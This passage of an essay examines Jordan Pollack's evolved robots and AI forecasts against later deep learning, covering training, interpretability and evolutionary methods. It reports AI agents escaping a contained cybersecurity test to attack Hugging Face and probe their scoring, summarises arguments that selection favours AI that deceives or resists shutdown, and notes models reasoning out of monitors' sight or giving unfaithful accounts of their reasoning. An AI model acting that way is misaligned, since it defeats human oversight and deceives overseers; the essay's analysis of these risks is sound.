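All three moved in the way the simulation predicted, but the limbs of the second and third slipped on the real surface. Lipson and Pollack concluded that their model of friction was unrealistic. The best performer in simulation lost the most, which is suggestive, though three robots are too few to establish a pattern. Selection keeps whatever scores well, including designs that benefit from an error in the simulated physics.

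HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) reported that the computer knew only the available parts, the physics of the environment and the goal of locomotion, and that people intervened only to insert the motors. The report left out that people had also designed the standard joint, bar and motor mount that a program used to turn the evolved stick figures into solid objects, and had chosen which robots to print. But people did not design any of the three bodies or decide how they should move, so the experiment supports Pollack's claim for simple machines. It is harder to say how far the method would extend. The roboticist Maja Mataric called the work an amazing feat but told HPCwire that it was not at all clear how to evolve and manufacture sensors, which a robot needs for almost any useful job.

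### What Pollack was afraid of

The *New York Times* described the system as a robot that makes its own robots, and reporters asked whether this was dangerous. Lipson and Pollack had partly invited the question by calling their system "a primitive replicating robot" in *Nature*. They added that the technology would need many further steps before it became dangerous, and cited an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, which warned that self-replicating technologies might one day escape human control. According to the Israeli science site Hayadan, Joy said of the robots that there are things people probably can do but shouldn't.

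Pollack was less worried. *System Creates 'Robotic Life'--Automatically* (Molloy, 2000) excerpts a *Washington Post* report in which he said, "This isn't some out-of-control 'Terminator.'" In his 2001 interview with Edge, he withdrew the word "replicating", saying that his system designed a machine for a purpose and then built it. He argued that robots on this scale could not reproduce out of control because they would need factories and raw materials, and no robot was going to "eat an old fax machine to make babies". He agreed with Joy that artificial chemistries, genetically engineered species and tiny weapons carried risks, but thought pollution, disease and war were much greater risks.

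He did allow "a very slight risk" that a large computer network would become self-aware. He said nobody understands how billions of neurons become a coherent personality, so nobody can tell whether a million servers might organize themselves similarly. He had once proposed to the Pentagon a project to watch communications and power networks for signs of artificial life. But in the near term he worried more that ordinary viruses, spreading through Microsoft's email software, would cripple critical infrastructure.

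In 2005 Pollack wrote an article for *Wired* called "Ethics for the Robot Age". *Ethical Questions For The Age Of Robots*, a Slashdot post by the user balancedi, listed some of its questions, including whether robots should eat, whether they should excrete, and whether they should be like us. Many readers found the first two absurd or thought engineers should settle them. One pointed out that any working robot gets its energy from somewhere and so competes with people for resources, which suggests that the questions were less silly than they sounded.

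Brandeis University's *Scholarship and Biography* lists Pollack as professor emeritus. He doesn't seem to have said anything publicly about AI since 2020, but his earlier predictions can still be compared with what has happened.

### Humanoids within centuries

Pollack said in 2001 that there would be no general-purpose humanoid robot "for centuries". His reasons were mostly economic. He supposed that a robot vacuum cleaner would cost five million dollars to develop and sell for $5,000, while an ordinary one cost a hundred. He also imagined ten engineers working for five years, at $100,000 a year each, on a specialized robot with only ten buyers, and said that each robot would have to sell for ten million dollars. By his figures, the salaries come to $5 million, or $500,000 a robot, which is still too much for most purposes. His solution was to automate design, so that an industry could produce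 hundreds of kinds of cheap, dumb machines, each for one job.

In 2002 iRobot, a company co-founded by Rodney Brooks, began selling the Roomba vacuum cleaner for about $200. Pollack was right that a useful household robot would be dumb and specialized, but human engineers designed the Roomba, and mass-market sales paid for their work.

Humanoid robots have taken longer, but far less than centuries. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control a humanoid's whole body and adapt to a different robot within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. The article added that the robots were still slow and clumsy at the most fiddly tasks. Mercedes-Benz has also tested humanoids in its factories.

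None of these is yet the household servant Pollack had in mind. Parada (2026) acknowledges in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots are still pre-programmed or remotely operated for narrow, repetitive work. But the forecast of several hundred years looks badly wrong after twenty-five. Pollack assumed that each new robot would need its own expensive design, so generality could only add to the cost. A model that can control many bodies spreads its development cost over all of them, so generality can save money.

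### Software that gets out

Pollack's predictions about software were more accurate. He correctly expected programs on networks to cause trouble well before robots did. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills that was supposed to be contained. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

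This fits neither of the software dangers that Pollack described. A virus in 2001 did what its author had written it to do, but nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. The slight risk Pollack saw depended on a network becoming self-aware, but what these agents did can be explained without deciding whether they were. Software can cause this kind of harm if it is capable, has a goal and can reach other people's computers.

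### Whether evolved systems are safer

Pollack's robots were harmless because they could only crawl, had no sensors and could not make parts. A hand-designed robot with the same limits would have been just as harmless. A system is not safer just because nobody designed it to have a mind, since evolution has also produced dangerous things such as tigers and smallpox.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that selection makes AI more dangerous. AI systems vary, developers copy and adapt the successful ones, and companies under competitive pressure keep those that spread best. Hendrycks expected this to favour systems that gain influence, resist being switched off and deceive people when doing so benefits them, much as natural selection has favoured selfish behaviour in animals.

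The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that this confuses two kinds of selection. Wild animals survive by serving their own interests, but under domestication people decide which animals breed, and they have often chosen docile ones. Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication, since people choose which systems to keep and can choose obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems began to reproduce and compete without human supervision, in effect going feral.

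The reply is convincing about Pollack's robots, which were thoroughly domesticated. People decided how the robots were scored, and the robots reproduced only when people ran the program. But domestication protects people only as well as they can measure the traits they care about, because breeders get what they select for, which may differ from what they want. Lipson and Pollack wanted robots that crawl well, but selected for distance in a simulation that modeled friction inaccurately. Similarly, a company that wants honest AI systems has to select those that appear honest in its tests, which may favor systems that are good at passing tests.

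Pollack's long-term aim also makes his reassurances harder to rely on. He and Lipson wrote in *Nature* that artificial life would need full autonomy in design and manufacture, and that synthetic creatures could "sustain their own evolution" only once they had it. This is close to the feral condition on which Hendrycks and his critics agree. In 2001 Pollack could point out that no robot controlled its own factory, but the full success of his research programme would have removed that safeguard.

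## What deep learning has confirmed and contradicted

About six years after Pollack's essay, deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) began to displace other methods across AI. Its success bears on four easily confused claims: that hand-built symbolic models were a dead end, that AI should stop imitating the human mind, that intelligence needs no central model or explicit reasoning, and that evolution and self-organization are the best way to produce intelligence. Pollack clearly wanted AI to set the mind aside and learn from evolution. The claim about central models belongs more to Brooks, though Pollack came close to it in his 2001 remarks about the brain.

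### Hand-built symbols

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and "deserved" ought to get a much higher one than "grapes". Suppose the writer's next word was "deserved" and the network gave it a probability of only 0.2. The training program measures the error, L, as the negative logarithm of that probability:

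L = −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61

The error would be zero if the network had been certain of the right word. The program then uses calculus to work out, for every weight in the network, how much a small change in that weight would change L. This calculation runs backwards from the output through the layers, so its name is backpropagation. Finally the program shifts all the weights at once:

new weight = old weight − η × (change in L per unit change in the weight)

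Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and developers repeat it over trillions of words. It applies the same arithmetic to a poem as to a tax form, without understanding either, so it is mindless in the sense that interested Pollack.

Deep networks overtook hand-coding most visibly in 2012, in a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network that learned its own visual features. Its five best guesses left out the right category for 15% of the photographs, compared with 26% for the best rival, which used features designed by hand.

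Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build what they know about a subject into their programs, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a general method that can exploit more computation overtakes those programs. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, for example, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think" doesn't work in the long run.

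Some of the history complicates this account. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second, but it scored them with thousands of features that its makers had designed with help from grandmasters. Symbolic AI researchers also invented the technique of searching through explicit moves. The networks that succeeded at vision look for the same pattern at every place in an image, a design that the computer scientist Kunihiko Fukushima adapted from studies of the visual cortex, so copying some of the brain's layout did help, unlike copying people's accounts of their own thinking.

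Sutton's explanation also differs from Pollack's, which blamed AI's stagnation on its preoccupation with the mind. But researchers had known how to train networks by backpropagation since the 1980s and lacked the data and computing power to get much out of it. According to Agüera y Arcas and Manyika's *AI Is Evolving*, from about 2006, the year of Pollack's essay, manufacturers could no longer make transistors run faster, so they turned to chips with many processors working in parallel. Parallel chips designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks very well.

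Hand-coding does look like a dead end for capturing common sense, though. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika point out that nobody still knows how to write exact procedures for recognizing objects or understanding language. A current language model can distinguish Rudolph, who flies in the song, from real reindeer, which don't fly, without anyone having listed the exception.

### Imitating the human mind

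Jacob Browning, a philosopher of AI at New York University, interpreted deep learning in a similar way to Pollack in a December 2020 essay for the magazine *Noema*, calling it "mindless learning". On his account, learning requires many trials, some way of varying the response, and a signal of whether one response is better than another, but not a learner who thinks. He argued that neural networks learn this way, as evolution and markets do.

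Critics had complained that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, didn't understand the world. Browning replied that it had adapted to a different niche, the world of text, and that people who mocked it for failing to be human overlooked its success there. He also thought that imitating natural intelligence would waste AI's potential. Evolution can only modify what it has already produced, so it could get from dinosaurs to birds but not from dinosaurs to octopuses. Living things therefore occupy a small part of the space of possible intelligences, and machines could explore the rest.

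Both of Browning's main examples depend more on people than he allows. One is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hardly any human player would have considered the move. Browning attributes it to 30 million trials, but AlphaGo had started by learning to predict the moves in about 160,000 games that people had played online. The other example is GPT-3, which he describes as guessing hidden words at random, but gradient descent calculates each adjustment to make the network favor the word that the writer chose. The training score therefore measures how well the network imitates human authors.

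Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), makes the opposing case. It argues that individual people are less clever than they think. Most participants in one study couldn't draw where a bicycle's pedals and chain go, including people who cycled often. The chapter argues that humanity's achievements are collective, and that a model trained on human writing is a compressed version of that collective intelligence. It concludes that such models "are human intelligence", whether or not they resemble individual people.

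That goes too far if it implies that the models work the way people do. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned this explanation from people's accounts of addition, separately from learning how to add.

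Language models imitate what minds produce without copying how minds produce it. Browning is right about the training process, but that process adapts models to a record of human thought, much as evolution adapts fish to water. This counts heavily against looking for intelligence only outside the mind, because the richest material AI researchers ever found was what people had put in libraries and on the web.

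Language models are also awkward for Sutton, who had wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that language models mimic people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Developers have partly met this objection by adding a training stage in which a model attempts problems in mathematics and programming and a program rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them that way. This stage still starts from a model that has learned from human text. Browning himself argued in an August 2022 essay in Noema that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human understanding.

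### Plans and written reasoning

Brooks's robots explored a laboratory without a central model or a plan. Lindsey and colleagues investigated whether a language model has anything similar. Because a single artificial neuron often responds to many unrelated things, they trained a substitute network that approximately reproduced the language model's internal activity using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable idea, such as a particular word or rhyme. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and observing its output.

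In one experiment, the researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, since it produces one word at a time. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like", which prepares for the comparison. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model wrote a different lead-up that suited "habit". Similar interventions at any other point in the line did not affect the ending.

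They then inserted either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". So the model had been choosing words to lead up to one it had not yet written.

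The experiment is good evidence that planning occurs, but it doesn't show how common planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes.

They found internal steps in answers to factual questions too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time, as did the two pathways for addition. Brooks was right that competent behaviour doesn't require a single central planner, but these networks do contain representations and use them to plan. At the workshop that *Foundations of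 Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* records, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tentatively defined intelligence as involving a model of oneself and one's surroundings that can be run to make predictions. Gradient descent has produced at least parts of such a model without anyone designing them, just as evolution produced rats that know their way around a maze.

The case for explicit reasoning is stronger still. Most language models compute each new word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much they can work out before writing it. If a model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in later steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a large model a few examples with worked steps, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. Two years later OpenAI trained a model, o1, to reason at length before answering.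 It solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

Still, a capable system may not need to write its steps down. Antikythera's *Generality*, another chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book, describes how *Portia* spiders solve surprisingly hard problems with tiny brains by working patiently through many small steps. It suggests that the greatest advantage of a big brain may be doing quickly and in parallel what would otherwise take many steps. Something similar may be happening in AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

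A model may reason without writing out its steps. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Such networks pass their numbers through some of the same layers several times before producing a word, so they still work in steps, but the steps are not in words. When a model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning isn't always what produced the answer. A reader's comment on Anthropic's post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* compared the rabbit poem with a case in which Claude settled on the result of a calculation and then found steps that led to it.

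Explicit symbols have meanwhile returned in mathematics. Hand-written rules failed as a substitute for learning, but they are very good at catching the mistakes of learned systems. In a formal language such as Lean, a small program checks that every step of a proof follows exact rules. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean a day later. As in Cyc, the hand-built store of common sense, each step is valid and open to inspection. Lean also has the advantage that mathematical definitions leave no room for exceptions such as flying reindeer.

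### Evolution against gradient descent

All the networks described so far in this section learned mainly by gradient descent. Evolution did less because it relies on random changes, which are less efficient in large networks. In a network with n weights, a small random change to all of them typically makes only about 1/√n as much progress as an equally large change along the gradient, and half the time it makes the network worse. That fraction is about 1/63 for the 3,980 weights of Pollack and Blair's backgammon player and about 1/32,000 for a billion weights. But evolution requires only a score, so it can also work on things that have no gradient, such as the text of a program or the number of bars in a robot.

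AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the most successful program to learn as the backgammon player did, by playing against itself. People gave it the rules of chess, a network design and a method for searching possible moves, but no human games. Some randomness in its choice of moves made the games vary. The search usually found better moves than the network chose alone, and gradient descent trained the network to prefer those moves and to predict who would win. After about 44 million training games, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing six.

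AlphaZero's predecessor for Go still kept a reigning champion, which a newer version replaced only if it won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped these contests and continually updated one network. That supports Pollack and Blair's view that a program can learn entirely from self-play, and Tesauro's view that the method of learning from it matters a great deal.

In 2025 Xin Qiu, Risto Miikkulainen and colleagues used random variation to train language models with billions of weights. They made 30 copies of a model at a time, adding different random noise to every weight in each copy. They then scored the copies on a set of problems and moved the original towards the noise that had scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle this method, known as an evolution strategy, beat the standard ways of training models by reward. This is surprising because 30 random directions are very few among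 billions. The likely reason it worked is that gradient descent had already brought the model near many good solutions, so it didn't matter much which of them the noise favoured.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies selection to programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a language model that takes some of the better programs in a population and "mutates" them, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, that scores the results. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up calculations on encrypted data, adds that only correct, high-ranking programs go back into the population. The system can also keep separate populations, or preserve the best program of each kind, so that one early success doesn't displace all the others. Its best-known discovery is a way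 to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice.

This is close to what Pollack wanted. He had noticed that almost all random strings of machine code are useless, and a language model avoids this problem because its edits usually make sense as code. But the model learned to make such edits from programs that people wrote, so the variation is far from blind.

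People also have to supply the goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that a user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem and a starting program, usually a naive one. Experts then spent many months finding hidden constraints and the scores that would guide it to valid solutions. Lipson and Pollack had met the same difficulty when their simulation of crawling robots got friction wrong. The language model seems easier to replace. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that can run on freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

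People supplied far less to the self-replicating programs that Agüera y Arcas's group described in 2024. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika explain that each program began as a random string of 64 bytes, and that only eight of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. An average string therefore contained two instructions. The group found that copying could emerge even without random mutations, because programs overwrote parts of one another when they ran. This is good evidence for self-organization, but these programs do nothing except copy themselves. AlphaEvolve produces useful mathematics because people and a trained model supply much of what the random strings lacked.

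Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, nevertheless proposes replacing gradient descent entirely with blind variation and selection, in a simulated ecology where small networks compete for energy. Zare's reason is that any score only approximates what people want. For instance, people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so models trained on their ratings learn to flatter. Zare argues that a system with no such score would have nothing to exploit, but concedes that the rule for distributing energy is itself a designed criterion, and that a network could thrive under it without doing anything useful. The proposal is still theoretical.

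There is better evidence that rewarding progress toward a goal can make the goal harder to reach. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, whose work Zare cites, evolved controllers for simulated robots in mazes where heading straight for the exit leads into a dead end. When they rewarded closeness to the exit, evolution solved the hardest maze in three of 40 runs. When they ignored the exit and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, it succeeded in 39. Novelty alone would be a poor guide to writing sensible text, however, because almost any random string of words is new, whereas a maze has a limited number of places to end up.
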